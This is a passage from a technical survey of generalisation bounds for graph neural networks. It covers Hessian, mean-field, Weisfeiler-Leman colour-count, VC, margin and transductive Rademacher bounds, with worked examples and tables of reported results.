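The example uses the logistic loss, which has no upper limit. A network with a constant output has an expected error rate of 50%, and its training error differs from this by roughly 1/(2√m) whatever its weights are. The lower bound therefore does not rule out a much better guarantee for the error rate.

An intermediate step of the proof gives a more realistic bound on the generalisation gap, using the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace measures how much the loss rises on average when noise moves the weights. Ju and colleagues found that this quantity matched the scale of the measured gaps. However, the formula is a guarantee only if it uses the largest trace over all graphs that the distribution can produce, and researchers can measure the trace only on the graphs they have.

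Ju and colleagues also used the Hessian to motivate a training method. At each step, it averages the gradients of the loss at weights with random noise added and with the same noise subtracted. They used it to fine-tune pretrained five-layer networks on five molecular datasets. On Tox21, it reached a ROC-AUC of 79.3%, compared with 77.5% for early stopping. It beat the best competing regularisation method on each dataset by 0.4 to 1.4 points. These results support training for noise tolerance, whether or not the bound is tight.

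### Very wide networks

All of these bounds grow with the width r and become infinite for an infinitely wide network. *Generalization Error of Graph Neural Networks in the Mean-field Regime* (Aminian, He and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds that do not depend on the width. It studies networks with one message-passing layer whose output is the average of r hidden units, each with its own weights. The order of the units does not matter, so a network can be described by r points in the space of one unit's weights. As r grows, these points approach a smooth distribution. In this mean-field description, training selects a distribution over the weights of a single unit.

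Let Q be the trained distribution and P a prior fixed in advance. Training minimises the training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/α, so a larger α allows Q to move further from P. For convex losses, the Gibbs measure is the only minimiser. Let A be the product of a unit's largest possible output and the loss's Lipschitz constant, and assume the readout is an average.

The Rademacher route has three steps:

1. Take all distributions whose KL divergence from P is at most H. This class does not depend on the data, and its Rademacher complexity is at most the largest unit output times √(2H/m).
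2. Show that the trained distribution always belongs to such a class. Aminian and colleagues bound the symmetrised divergence, KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q), by 2Aα, so H = 2Aα is enough.
3. Apply the contraction lemma and the generalisation theorem. The complexity term is 4A · √(Aα/m).

The second route uses functional derivatives, which describe how a quantity changes when a whole distribution changes slightly. Aminian and colleagues replace one training graph with a new one and let k be the average KL divergence between the two trained distributions. They show that the average generalisation gap is at most A · √(k/2) and at least m · k/(2α). Both can hold only if √k is at most √2 · αA/m, and substituting this into the upper limit gives

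average generalisation gap ≤ αA²/m

The functional-derivative bound falls as 1/m, where m is the number of training graphs, while the Rademacher bound falls as 1/√m. With A = 1 and α = 100, the Rademacher bound is 1.26 for 1,000 training graphs and 0.40 for 10,000. The functional-derivative bound is 0.10 for 1,000 graphs and 0.01 for 10,000.

The faster rate applies only to the average gap over all possible training sets, whereas the Rademacher bound holds for a single randomly drawn set with probability 1 − δ. The faster rate also assumes that α is fixed and that training finds the exact solution of the regularised problem, which practical training only approximates. A close fit to the labels requires a larger α, and if α grows in proportion to m, the bound does not fall as m increases.

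Aminian and colleagues also measured the gap between test and training loss for widths from 4 to 256, with ten runs per setting and α = 100. The table shows the results when 70% of the graphs were used for training. The block-model graphs are synthetic and have random labels.

| Network and data | Width 4 | Width 32 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, PROTEINS, average readout | 0.0026 | 0.00023 | 0.000017 |
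| Message-passing network, PROTEINS, average readout | 0.00021 | 0.000023 | 0.0000022 |
| GCN, block-model graphs, average readout | 0.00066 | 0.000034 | 0.0000029 |
| GCN, block-model graphs, sum readout | 0.32 | 0.033 | 0.0007 |

The gap shrinks as the width increases, and Aminian and colleagues conclude that bounds which grow with the width do not capture this trend. But the gaps are too small to be evidence of good generalisation. PROTEINS has about 330 test graphs in this setting. If the losses of individual graphs varied by only 0.01, chance would make the test and training averages differ by about 0.0005, which is 30 times the gap at width 256. The wide networks must have given an output close to 0 for almost every graph, so they had learned very little.

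Averaging over units probably contributes to this, because it makes each unit's gradient shrink as 1/r, and Aminian and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width. Morris and colleagues trained their networks until the wide ones fitted almost all the labels, and found the opposite trend.

### The objection to bounds over a whole class

Better formulas may not be enough to make the bounds useful. Vasileiou and colleagues describe any bound that adds a capacity term for the whole function class as pessimistic, because it has to hold even for the worst function in the class, which training may not choose.

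In the examples of Nagarajan and Kolter, mentioned earlier, even a bound over only the trained networks is close to 1. In the simplest example, each input has a part that determines the label and many dimensions of pure noise. The trained classifier relies on the first part but also picks up the noise in its training examples. Flipping the sign of the noise in every training example produces a second sample that is just as likely as the first, and the classifier mislabels all of it. A uniform bound has to hold for almost every sample paired with any trained classifier, including this pair, so it is close to 1 even though the classifier does well on nearly all new data.

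This can affect GNNs too. Liao and colleagues point out that a GCN applied to graphs with a single node each is an ordinary ReLU network, so a class of GNNs has any problem that ordinary networks have. This does not show that trained GNNs memorise noise in this way on molecules or social networks. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, the objection also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds for a single trained network, because those bounds still hold for all weights at once.

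An alternative to uniform bounds is to analyse the training algorithm. Verma and Zhang (2019), as described by Vasileiou and colleagues, study how much a trained one-layer GCN changes when one training example is removed. Their bound contains the factor λ^(2T), where T is the number of training steps and λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph filter. With a normalised filter, λ is 1, so the factor stays at 1. Liao and colleagues note that with the unnormalised Laplacian, λ exceeds 1 whenever any node has more than one neighbour. At λ = 2, the factor after 100 steps is about 10⁶⁰.

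Another reply is to use a smaller class that still contains every network training can produce. Aminian and colleagues do this in their Rademacher analysis, where the penalty KL(Q‖P)/α keeps the trained distribution close to the prior for every possible sample. Like strict weight limits, a penalty strong enough to give a small bound may prevent the network from fitting the true labels. Without such a penalty, the class has to depend on the data, as in the algorithm-dependent bounds described earlier.

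### Using the bounds only to rank models

A more modest use of a bound is to rank networks by their gaps, which Karczewski and colleagues' high correlations for equivariant networks support.

*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) tests the idea for predictions on single nodes, using 18 configurations of each of five architectures on nine datasets. The bound includes the highest rate at which the network's output changes between any two nodes. The table gives the rank correlation between the bound and the measured gap for one architecture, SGC, a simplified GCN. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The last column replaces the highest rate of change with the 90th percentile.

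| Dataset | With the maximum | With the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| PubMed | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Computers | −0.51 | 0.13 |
| Squirrel | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Roman-empire | 0.67 | 0.85 |

A few extreme pairs dominate the maximum, which inflates the bound and makes it rank the configurations poorly. On Cora, PubMed and Squirrel, the bound is almost useless for ranking. Using the percentile instead ranks the configurations well on most datasets, including these three, but the theorem's guarantee requires the maximum.

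Measures based on the Hessian also rank networks well by generalisation gap. *Flatness After All?* (2025), which covers neural networks in general, reports a Kendall correlation of 0.84 between the gap and a measure of how many directions in weight space have high curvature. If there are no ties, the measure puts 92% of all pairs of networks in the right order. Approximations that take less computation reached 0.78 and 0.68. These measures describe a single trained network, whereas a Rademacher complexity describes a class of functions.

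For GNNs on whole graphs, Maskey and colleagues derive a bound from the structural similarity between training and test graphs. They report that it closely follows the measured gaps on real datasets, with values around 10⁴, compared with about 10¹⁶ for Liao and colleagues' bound. A bound of 10⁴ on an error rate is vacuous, so the agreement can only be in how the bound and the gap rise and fall together. The comparison also suggests that using information about the graphs tightens the bound more than analysing the weights more finely. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes the same view, criticising existing bounds for depending mainly on weight norms, graph filters and depth, and proposing a measure of how much the graph structure influences learning.

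Choosing between networks requires their training errors as well as a ranking of their generalisation gaps, even if that ranking is perfect, because the networks with the largest gaps can also have the best test accuracy, as Morris and colleagues' wide networks did.

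## Counting the graphs a network can tell apart

The bounds in the last two sections depend on the size of the weights, and on real datasets they came out far above 1. Another kind of bound needs no limit on the weights. Every message-passing network, whatever its weights, gives the same output for certain pairs of different graphs, so it cannot fit opposite labels on them. The fewer training graphs a network can tell apart, the fewer random labelings it can fit.

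### The 1-WL test on two molecules

Decalin consists of two rings of six carbon atoms that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two rings of five carbon atoms connected by a bond. If we leave out the hydrogen atoms, as chemists often do, each molecule is a graph with ten nodes and eleven edges.

The one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL, is a procedure from 1968 for showing that two graphs differ. It starts by giving the same colour to all nodes with the same features. In each round, two nodes that have the same colour get different colours if their neighbours' colours differ, counting repeats. The test stops when a round splits no colour. If some colour then occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are different. If all the counts match, the test is inconclusive.

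| Round | Colours | Atoms of each colour, decalin | Atoms of each colour, bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Carbon | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Three neighbours; two neighbours | 2; 8 | 2; 8 |
| 2 | Junction atom; next to a junction; all others | 2; 4; 4 | 2; 4; 4 |

The third round leaves the colouring unchanged. In both molecules, a junction atom has one junction and two next-to-junction neighbours, an atom next to a junction has one junction and one ordinary neighbour, and an ordinary atom has one neighbour of each non-junction colour. The colour counts match, so the test cannot separate the two molecules. Ayday and colleagues give a simpler pair, a ring of ten nodes and two separate rings of five. Every node there has two neighbours, so all the nodes keep the same colour in every round.

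A message-passing layer uses the same information as a round of the test. Suppose that all nodes of the same colour have the same vector before a layer. Two nodes that still have the same colour after the next round then receive the same messages, so the layer gives them the same new vector. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that the two molecules have the same collection of node vectors after the last one. The readout does not depend on the order of the nodes, so f(decalin) = f(bicyclopentyl) for every choice of weights. If one is toxic and the other is not, the network misclassifies one of them. Vasileiou and colleagues credit two papers from 2019 with showing that 1-WL limits every message-passing architecture in this way.

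The colour of a whole graph is the list of its node colours with their counts, so decalin and bicyclopentyl have the same graph colour. A network with L layers can separate only graphs that the test separates within L rounds.

### From the number of colours to a bound

Carrasco and colleagues turn this limitation into a bound on Rademacher complexity. If the m training graphs have p different colours and all outputs lie between −1 and 1, then

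R_S(F) ≤ √(p/m)

A final tanh is enough to keep the outputs in this range. The proof starts by grouping the graphs by colour. Let m_j be the number of training graphs with colour j, f_j the network's output for all of them, and Z_j the sum of their random signs. The agreement with the signs is then

(1/m) · (σ₁ f(G₁) + … + σₘ f(Gₘ)) = (1/m) · (f₁Z₁ + … + f_pZ_p)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the part that depends on the network from the part that depends on the signs:

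f₁Z₁ + … + f_pZ_p ≤ √(m₁f₁² + … + m_pf_p²) · √(Z₁²/m₁ + … + Z_p²/m_p)

The first square root is at most √m, because no output exceeds 1 in size and the m_j add up to m. The second is the same for every network, so we only need its average over the signs. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of the sum inside. The products of different signs average to zero, so the average of Z_j² is m_j and each of the p terms in the sum averages exactly 1. The average of the second square root is therefore at most √p, and dividing √m · √p by m gives the bound.

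A chemist can calculate p by running the test on the training molecules, without training a network. The generalisation theorem allows this because R_S may depend on the sample.

### Three samples of 100 graphs

The exact complexity is easy to calculate for the class of all functions that are constant on each colour. The best function outputs the sign of Z_j for every graph of colour j, so the supremum is (|Z₁| + … + |Z_p|)/m. The average of |Z| is 4.03 when Z is the sum of 25 random signs and 1.5 when it is the sum of four.

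| Colours among 100 graphs | Exact complexity | √(p/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 colours, 25 graphs each | 4 · 4.03 / 100 = 0.161 | 0.2 |
| 25 colours, 4 graphs each | 25 · 1.5 / 100 = 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 100 colours, 1 graph each | 100 · 1 / 100 = 1 | 1 |

The bound is close in all three cases. It is looser when some colours are much more common than others. If 97 of the 100 graphs have the same colour and the other three each have a colour of their own, the exact complexity is 0.109, but p is still 4 and the bound is 0.2. Applying Jensen's inequality to each colour separately gives the sharper bound (√m₁ + … + √m_p)/m, which is 0.128 here.

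Even the smallest value in the table does not give a useful guarantee with so few graphs. For 100 graphs and δ = 0.05, the confidence term alone is 0.41. The limit on the error rate of a network with outputs of ±1 and no training errors on the four-colour sample is therefore 0.57. With 10,000 graphs in 400 colours, the bound on the complexity is still 0.2, but the confidence term falls to 0.04 and the limit to 0.24.

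### Changing the sample

Another sample of 100 graphs would contain the colours in slightly different numbers. Carrasco and colleagues show that this changes the complexity only gradually. If the number of graphs of colour j differs by at most ε_j between two samples S and S′ of size m, then

|R_S(F) − R_S′(F)| ≤ (sum of all ε_j) / m

We can prove this by drawing one long sequence of random signs for each colour and using it from the start for both samples. For each colour, the two sums differ only in the extra graphs that one of the samples contains. Each extra graph changes the agreement by at most 1/m, because outputs are at most 1 in absolute value.

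Replacing one graph with another of a different colour changes two counts by 1 each, so the complexity changes by at most 2/m. The actual change can be much smaller. If the four colours occur 30, 20, 25 and 25 times instead of 25 times each, the bound on the change is 0.1, but the exact complexity of the class in the table falls by only 0.002, from 0.161 to 0.159.

The result is also least useful for varied datasets. If almost every graph has its own colour, a second sample may share hardly any colours with the first. The sum of the ε_j can then be as large as 2m. In that case the result only limits the change to 2, which is no constraint on a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

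### Stronger tests and the real colour counts

The proof requires only that graphs of the same colour get the same output. Carrasco and colleagues therefore extend it to any architecture for which some colouring procedure limits which graphs the network can distinguish. One stronger family of tests, k-WL, colours groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. Another option is to give every node extra features describing its surroundings, such as whether it belongs to a ring of five, which separates decalin from bicyclopentyl.

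A stronger test can split colours but not merge them, so p stays the same or increases. If a stronger test splits each of the 25 colours in the second sample into two colours with two graphs each, the exact complexity rises from 0.375 to 0.5 and the bound from 0.5 to 0.71. Carrasco and colleagues take this to confirm the common belief that greater expressive power (the ability to distinguish more graphs) worsens generalisation.

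They report no experiments, but Morris and colleagues had already counted colours on real datasets in *WL meet VC*. The table combines their counts, which cover all graphs in each dataset, with the accuracy of their width-64 networks. A network with no layers uses only the node features, not the edges.

| Dataset | Layers | Colours | √(p/m) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
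| ENZYMES, 600 graphs | 0 | 385 | 0.80 | 40.7% | 33.7% |
| | 1 | 595 | 1.00 | 66.7% | 52.3% |
| | 6 | 595 | 1.00 | 99.4% | 54.0% |
| MUTAGENICITY, 4,337 graphs | 0 | 2,819 | 0.81 | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| | 1 | 3,624 | 0.91 | 90.9% | 82.0% |
| | 3 | 4,317 | 1.00 | 99.4% | 82.8% |
| MCF-7, 27,770 graphs | 0 | 11,533 | 0.64 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| | 4 | 27,059 | 0.99 | 92.0% | 92.1% |

With at least one layer, the bound is 0.91 or more on every dataset, so it gives no useful guarantee. The two-class theorem also would not apply directly to ENZYMES, which has six classes. Because the bound is already close to 1, a stronger test could increase it only slightly. On ENZYMES, it could raise the number of colours from 595 to at most 600, and the bound from 0.996 to at most 1.

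A bound near 1 is not necessarily loose, since Maskey and colleagues also found a complexity close to 1 in their random-label experiment on MUTAGENICITY.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the colour counts influence generalisation, and the results on MUTAGENICITY support this. The gap between training and test accuracy grows with the number of colours and levels off at around 16 points once that number stops rising. The other two datasets fit this conclusion less well. On ENZYMES, the gap grows from 14 to 45 points between one layer and six, although the number of colours stays at 595. On MCF-7, the number of colours more than doubles but there is no gap. The deeper network barely improves on the one without layers, probably because always predicting the far more common class already gives high accuracy.

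Real-valued features make the count even less informative. Carrasco and colleagues assume the node features come from a finite set. If the features are measurements, two otherwise identical molecules get different colours when one measurement differs in the tenth decimal place. Then p equals m and the bound is 1, even if strict weight limits force the network to give both almost the same output. Carrasco and colleagues suggest replacing the colours with a measure of how similar two graphs are, but leave this to future work.

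### The VC dimension counts every possible graph

Morris and colleagues connected 1-WL to generalisation two years earlier, using the VC dimension. For graphs with at most n nodes and binary features, they showed that the VC dimension of networks with L layers equals the number of graphs that L rounds of 1-WL can distinguish.

One direction follows from the argument for decalin and bicyclopentyl. If the networks can label a set of graphs in every possible way, they can give any two of them different outputs, so no two can have the same colour. For the other direction, Morris and colleagues construct a network that computes the colours and then assigns each colour any desired label. Its width grows in proportion to n times the number of graphs.

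The VC dimension depends on all graphs that could occur, while p is the number of colours in the sample. There are about 12 million different ten-node graphs, even without features, and 1-WL can separate most of them. A VC bound for these graphs would therefore need many millions of training examples. If a sample of 1,000 molecules has only 40 colours, the Rademacher bound is 0.2.

Without a limit on graph size, the VC dimension is infinite. This is true even for networks with one layer and one trainable parameter, according to *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024). The Rademacher bound remains finite because p is never larger than m. The infinite value is also of little relevance to molecules. In one construction by Morris and colleagues, small networks can label b graphs in every possible way, but each graph has on the order of 2ᵇ nodes, or around a million when b is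 20.

Morris and colleagues also bound the VC dimension for networks of fixed width. This bound grows roughly with the number of weights, but only logarithmically with the number of colours in any one graph. A network in their class with width 16 and three layers has 1,601 parameters, so the bound exceeds the number of training graphs in many molecular datasets.

### Does expressive power cost generalisation?

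The colour bound shows that a more expressive class can fit more random labels, but this does not imply a larger error on new graphs. The guarantee improves if the training loss falls by more than the complexity rises. Suppose that the 100 graphs have 25 colours of four graphs each, and that in every colour two molecules are toxic and two are not. A plain message-passing network misclassifies at least half of the graphs, so its limit on the error rate is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.41 = 1.28. A stronger network that separates the toxic molecules from the others has no training errors, so its limit is 0 + 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91. The stronger network has the better guarantee despite its higher complexity, although neither guarantee is useful.

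Training may also pick a function with a much smaller gap than the worst one in the class. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, study this through the margin. They represent each graph by a vector that counts how many nodes have each colour in each round, and then separate the two classes with a linear function. Their margin is a distance: half the gap between the two classes in this vector space. They show that the VC dimension of such classifiers grows as

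(radius / margin)²

where the radius is that of a ball containing all the vectors. The number of colours does not appear, so additional colours do no harm in themselves. Doubling the margin at the same radius cuts the VC dimension to a quarter.

The earlier Rademacher bound for a GNN with fixed layers has the same ratio of radius to margin. In its complexity term, 2BC/(γ√m), the radius is C, the limit on the graph vectors, and the margin, measured as a distance, is γ/B. Franks and colleagues point out that their upper limit holds only for message-passing networks that act as linear classifiers on the graph vectors.

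In one of their examples, 1-WL separates every pair of different graphs after one round, yet no linear function of the colour counts can separate the two classes. They generated 1,000 such graphs for each of four sizes. Plain message-passing networks scored between 47.9% and 49.0% on test graphs, no better than guessing. When each node also had a feature marking whether it belonged to a particular small subgraph, the networks scored 100% at every size.

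The additional feature creates no new colours, since 1-WL already separates all the graphs. The colour bound is therefore the same for both networks, although one performs at chance and the other classifies every graph correctly. 1-WL expressive power does not explain this difference, which depends on whether the features arrange the graphs so that a simple function can separate the classes.

The margin bound would not have predicted the perfect score either. For graphs with 16 nodes, the linear classifier with the additional feature had a margin of 0.006. With vectors of length 1 and 900 training graphs, the term 2/(0.006 · √900) in the bound is about 11. For graphs with 128 nodes, the margin was 0.062, and the term is still slightly above 1.

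Additional features can also reduce the margin. Franks and colleagues construct pairs of graphs whose vectors move closer together when features are added. They also show that the margin must grow if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs with different labels is larger than the largest increase between graphs with the same label.

They then tested linear classifiers on real datasets without node labels, and on random graphs with 20 nodes where the label is the number of four-node cycles. The added features record whether a node lies on cycles of certain lengths.

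| Data | Added cycles | Margin | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | None | 0.090 | 79.9% | 68.1% |
| PROTEINS | 3 to 6 nodes | 0.050 | 92.1% | 64.9% |
| ENZYMES | None | 0.023 | 90.4% | 34.1% |
| ENZYMES | 3 and 4 nodes | 0.020 | 97.5% | 40.6% |
| Random graphs, edge probability 0.2 | None | Not separable | 48.7% | 5.4% |
| Random graphs, edge probability 0.2 | 4 nodes | 0.002 | 100% | 78.9% |
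| Random graphs, edge probability 0.3 | None | Not separable | 46.6% | 2.2% |
| Random graphs, edge probability 0.3 | 4 nodes | 0.002 | 100% | 7.3% |

On PROTEINS, the additional features worsen generalisation, as expected from the smaller margin. The gap more than doubles and test accuracy falls. On ENZYMES, the margin also shrinks a little, but test accuracy rises by 6.5 points. On the random graphs, the additional feature halves the gap at an edge probability of 0.2 and doubles it at 0.3. The denser graphs contain many more four-node cycles, so most labels probably occur only a few times in the training data. The additional feature raises test accuracy at both edge probabilities.

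A large margin helps only if training finds it. Franks and colleagues prove that it does for message-passing networks without non-linear functions, using an idealised form of gradient descent. They leave the question open for ordinary non-linear networks.

Maskey and colleagues ask which additional features help. In their theory, graphs that are similar in some specific respect tend to have the same label, and the expected test loss depends on the distance from each test graph to the nearest training graph. They measure this distance by comparing the graphs' computation trees, including additional features such as cycle counts. A more expressive network requires a distance that accounts for more features, which puts test graphs at least as far from the training graphs as before. Their bound therefore gets worse when a network distinguishes graphs by features that are irrelevant to the label.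 Adding expressive power up to the level the task requires does not increase the distance.

They tested this on random graphs labelled by whether the number of cycles with three or four nodes is above the median. All networks had a training accuracy above 99%. The table lists them from least to most expressive.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9% |
| With counts of 3-node cycles | 86.6% |
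| With counts of cycles up to 4 nodes | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to 7 nodes | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

Test accuracy peaks at the network whose features match the label, rather than falling from top to bottom as it would if more expressive power always hurt generalisation. The most expressive network could fit the training labels but does about as well on the test as the plain one, so distinguishing more graphs did not help. The evidence is limited because Maskey and colleagues chose the labels themselves and therefore knew which cycles mattered. They acknowledge that for real tasks the relevant kind of similarity is often unknown.

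Their theory also has the same weakness as the colour bound. It compares upper limits, and a higher limit for the more expressive network does not prove that its error is higher. Maskey and colleagues describe their bounds as qualitative guidelines. As of August 2026, *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* still lists as an open question whether a non-vacuous theory can identify which additions to a network provide useful expressive power without a complexity penalty.

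## Labelling the nodes of one graph

In every bound so far, m is the number of training graphs, but many tasks have only one graph. Cora, a common test case, is a network of 2,708 scientific papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper's features record the words it contains, and its label is one of seven research topics. Suppose we know the topics of 140 papers and want a GNN to predict the other 2,568. With m = 1, the confidence term of the theorem for independent samples is about 4.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

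We can count nodes instead. From here on, m is the number of labelled nodes, u the number of unlabelled nodes, and n = m + u. The earlier proof does not carry over directly, because it relies on replacing one molecule changing only that molecule's loss. If we replace one paper in Cora, its neighbours receive different messages. In a two-layer network on a graph with maximum degree 10, this can change the outputs of up to 101 nodes.

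The proof also replaces training molecules with independent new ones, but the nodes of one graph are not independent, and the GNN uses the features of unlabelled papers when it computes its outputs for labelled ones. Even the expected loss is hard to interpret, because it is an average over new draws from a distribution, but here we want the error on 2,568 particular papers.

The solution is to hold the whole graph and all its features fixed. A network with given weights then produces a fixed list of n outputs, one per node, and only the choice of which nodes have labels is random.

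### Labelled nodes as independent draws

*Generalization bounds for graph convolutional neural networks via Rademacher complexity* (Lv, 2021) studies a GCN with one hidden layer. Each node aggregates its neighbours' features, multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and applies an activation function such as ReLU. It then aggregates once more, takes the inner product with β and applies the activation function again, so there are two rounds of message passing.

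Lv acknowledges the dependence between nodes, but treats the features as fixed and uses the theorem for independent samples. This is valid if the labelled nodes are drawn independently at random from the n nodes, with replacement. The guarantee then applies to the average loss over all n nodes, including the labelled ones. When few nodes are labelled, this is close to the average loss on the unlabelled nodes.

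The random signs apply only to the m labelled nodes. Lv assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours, here written q and counting the node itself. The other limits are familiar: feature vectors have length at most B_x, β has length at most B_β, and the activation function has Lipschitz constant C_φ. The limit on W is B_F, and it applies to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The upper bound is

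R_S(F) ≤ 8 · C_φ² · B_x · B_F · B_β · λ · g · √(q/m)

The graph enters the bound through its filter, the matrix used for aggregation. λ is the filter's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. To get g, we take the largest filter entry for each of the q neighbour positions and add them up.

The 8 comes from using the contraction lemma three times, each of which contributes a factor of 2 because Lv's definition includes an absolute value. The width r does not appear because, with an activation function like ReLU, the network that best fits the signs can put all its weight on a single hidden unit, so extra units do not help if the Frobenius norm stays the same.

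Lv compares two filters. The unnormalised one adds up the vectors of a node and its neighbours, so every entry is 1, and both λ and g equal q. The normalised one averages these vectors and then adds the node's own vector again, so λ and g are both 2. The table gives the bound for m = 100 with all other limits set to 1, along with a lower bound explained below.

| Neighbours q | Unnormalised, upper | Unnormalised, lower | Normalised, upper | Normalised, lower |
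|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 253 | 8.0 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 796 | 32 | 0.32 |

The upper bound grows as q^2.5 for the unnormalised filter and as √q for the normalised one. In the discussion, Lv reports a smaller advantage for normalisation on random graphs with about ln n neighbours per node, where the rates are (ln n)^2.5/√m without it and (ln n)^1.5/√m with it. These rates leave out the size of the filter entries, which normalisation also reduces.

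Much of this advantage comes from scale. If every node has q neighbours, a sum is q times an average, so two rounds with ReLU make the scores q² times larger. Multiplying the scores and γ by the same factor does not change the bound on the error rate, so summing and averaging are equally good on such a graph. Normalisation matters more when degrees vary, because summing gives well-connected nodes much larger scores than the rest.

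### A lower bound for the same network

Lv also shows that the complexity can be almost as high as the upper bound. Lv gives every node the same feature vector of length B_x and uses a linear activation function, which satisfies the assumptions. Each function in the class then gives every labelled node the same output, which can be as large as C_φ² · B_x · B_F · B_β · h², where h is the sum of the filter entries in one row.

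The best constant prediction has the same sign as the majority of the random signs. Its average agreement with them is the constant's size times the average distance of a random walk from its start after m steps, divided by m. Lv sets this distance to √m, but it is about 0.8√m, so the table uses 0.8√m.

Both bounds fall as 1/√m and contain the same weight norms, so the dependence on m and on the norms cannot improve in general. The bounds differ by a factor that grows with the degree because of the eigenvalue, from 22 at q = 5 to 100 at q = 100. An earlier line of Lv's proof uses the length of the aggregated features instead of the eigenvalue, and in this example that expression stays within a factor of about ten of the lower bound at any degree.

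This lower bound, like Ju and colleagues' for whole graphs, relies on networks that give every input the same output, so it does not rule out a much better guarantee for the error rate.

In Lv's bound, the number of labelled nodes, m, replaces the number of training graphs. The total number of nodes, n, matters only if the degrees or the eigenvalue grow with it. However, the final theorem uses n in the confidence term where it should use m, since only m nodes are labelled. For Cora with 140 labels and δ = 0.05, this error makes the term 0.05 instead of 0.23.

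### Signs that can be zero

The assumption of independent draws is unnecessary if we analyse the random split itself. El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014), in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*, take n fixed points with fixed labels, choose m of them at random without repetition, and bound the error on the remaining u. Their complexity measure is

R_tr(F) = (1/m + 1/u) · average over σ of [ supremum over f in F of (σ₁ f(1) + … + σₙ f(n)) ]

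Here f(i) is the output for node i, and the sum includes the unlabelled nodes. Each σᵢ is +1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, where p = mu/n².

The zeros come from the proof, which replaces the ghost sample with a second random split of the same nodes. A node labelled in both splits, or in neither, cancels out when we compare the splits. A node labelled in only one split counts as +1 or −1, depending on which split. Each of these two values has probability p = (m/n) · (u/n). For Cora with 140 labels, p is about 0.049, so about 90% of the signs are zero.

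If the outputs are +1 and −1, a class that can fit every labeling has R_tr = 2 instead of 1, because the definition of R_tr already includes the theorem's factor of 2. With 100 labelled and 400 unlabelled nodes, the class of two constant functions has an R_tr of about 0.13, while twice its ordinary complexity on 100 examples is 0.16.

McDiarmid's inequality needs independent inputs, and nodes drawn without replacement are not independent. El-Yaniv and Pechyony therefore prove a version for random splits. Swapping a labelled node with an unlabelled one changes the gap between the average losses on the two sets by at most 1/m + 1/u. The swap does not change the graph or features, so the outputs stay the same and the influence of nodes on one another is no longer a problem.

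With probability at least 1 − δ over the split, every function in F satisfies

error rate on the unlabelled nodes ≤ average margin loss on the labelled nodes + R_tr(F)/γ + 5.05 · (1/m + 1/u) · √min(m, u) + √( (1/m + 1/u) · ln(1/δ) / 2 )

where min(m, u) is the smaller of the two numbers. The last term leaves out a factor that is almost exactly 1. The term with 5.05 is the price of independent signs, because the number of non-zero signs varies while a real split always has exactly m labelled nodes.

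In this theorem, the class may also depend on the edges and on the features of all nodes, including the unlabelled ones, because the features and edges are not random. Under the inductive theorem, a chemist who chooses a class after seeing the training molecules invalidates the guarantee. The choice of class still must not depend on the known labels.

The last two terms do not depend on the network. For δ = 0.05, they add up to:

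| Labelled nodes | Unlabelled nodes | Sum of the last two terms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.77 |
| 140 | 2,568 | 0.56 |
| 1,354 | 1,354 | 0.32 |
| 2,568 | 140 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.12 |

For Cora with 140 labels, the theorem cannot guarantee an error rate below 56% for any network. With fewer than 40 labels, it is vacuous for graphs of any size.

In the bound, the number of labelled nodes or the number of unlabelled nodes, whichever is smaller, replaces the number of training graphs. This value is 140 whether 2,568 papers are labelled and 140 predicted, or 140 are labelled and 2,568 predicted. El-Yaniv and Pechyony explain that the average over a small test set varies a lot from split to split, so a tight guarantee for it is impossible even if the network is well trained.

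### Repeated aggregation and boosting

*Optimization and Generalization Analysis of Transduction through Gradient Boosting* (Oono and Suzuki, 2020) applies this theorem to multi-scale GNNs. Such a network makes a prediction after each round of aggregation and adds up these predictions. Training uses boosting, which adds one component at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining error.

The component after t rounds has transductive complexity at most

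D_t · ‖P_t X‖ / √(mu)

where X contains the features of all n nodes and P_t is the matrix that performs the aggregation. ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, and D_t depends on the weight limits. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the norm of X is at most √n. For Cora with 140 labels, a first component with two layers of weights and all limits equal to 1 has D_t = 5.7 and a complexity of at most 0.49. That is far below the values in the previous sections, but the 0.56 from the table pushes the total above 1.

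Further rounds can lower the complexity. In a connected, non-bipartite graph, the normalised adjacency matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1, and all others are smaller in absolute value. Each round multiplies the component of the features along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so five rounds shrink a component with eigenvalue 0.5 to about 3% of its original size.

After many rounds, the part of the features that remains is proportional to the square root of each node's degree, so the features can distinguish two papers only by their numbers of citation links. Practitioners call this over-smoothing. It lowers the complexity by removing information the network needs. The two constant functions similarly have low complexity but high training loss.

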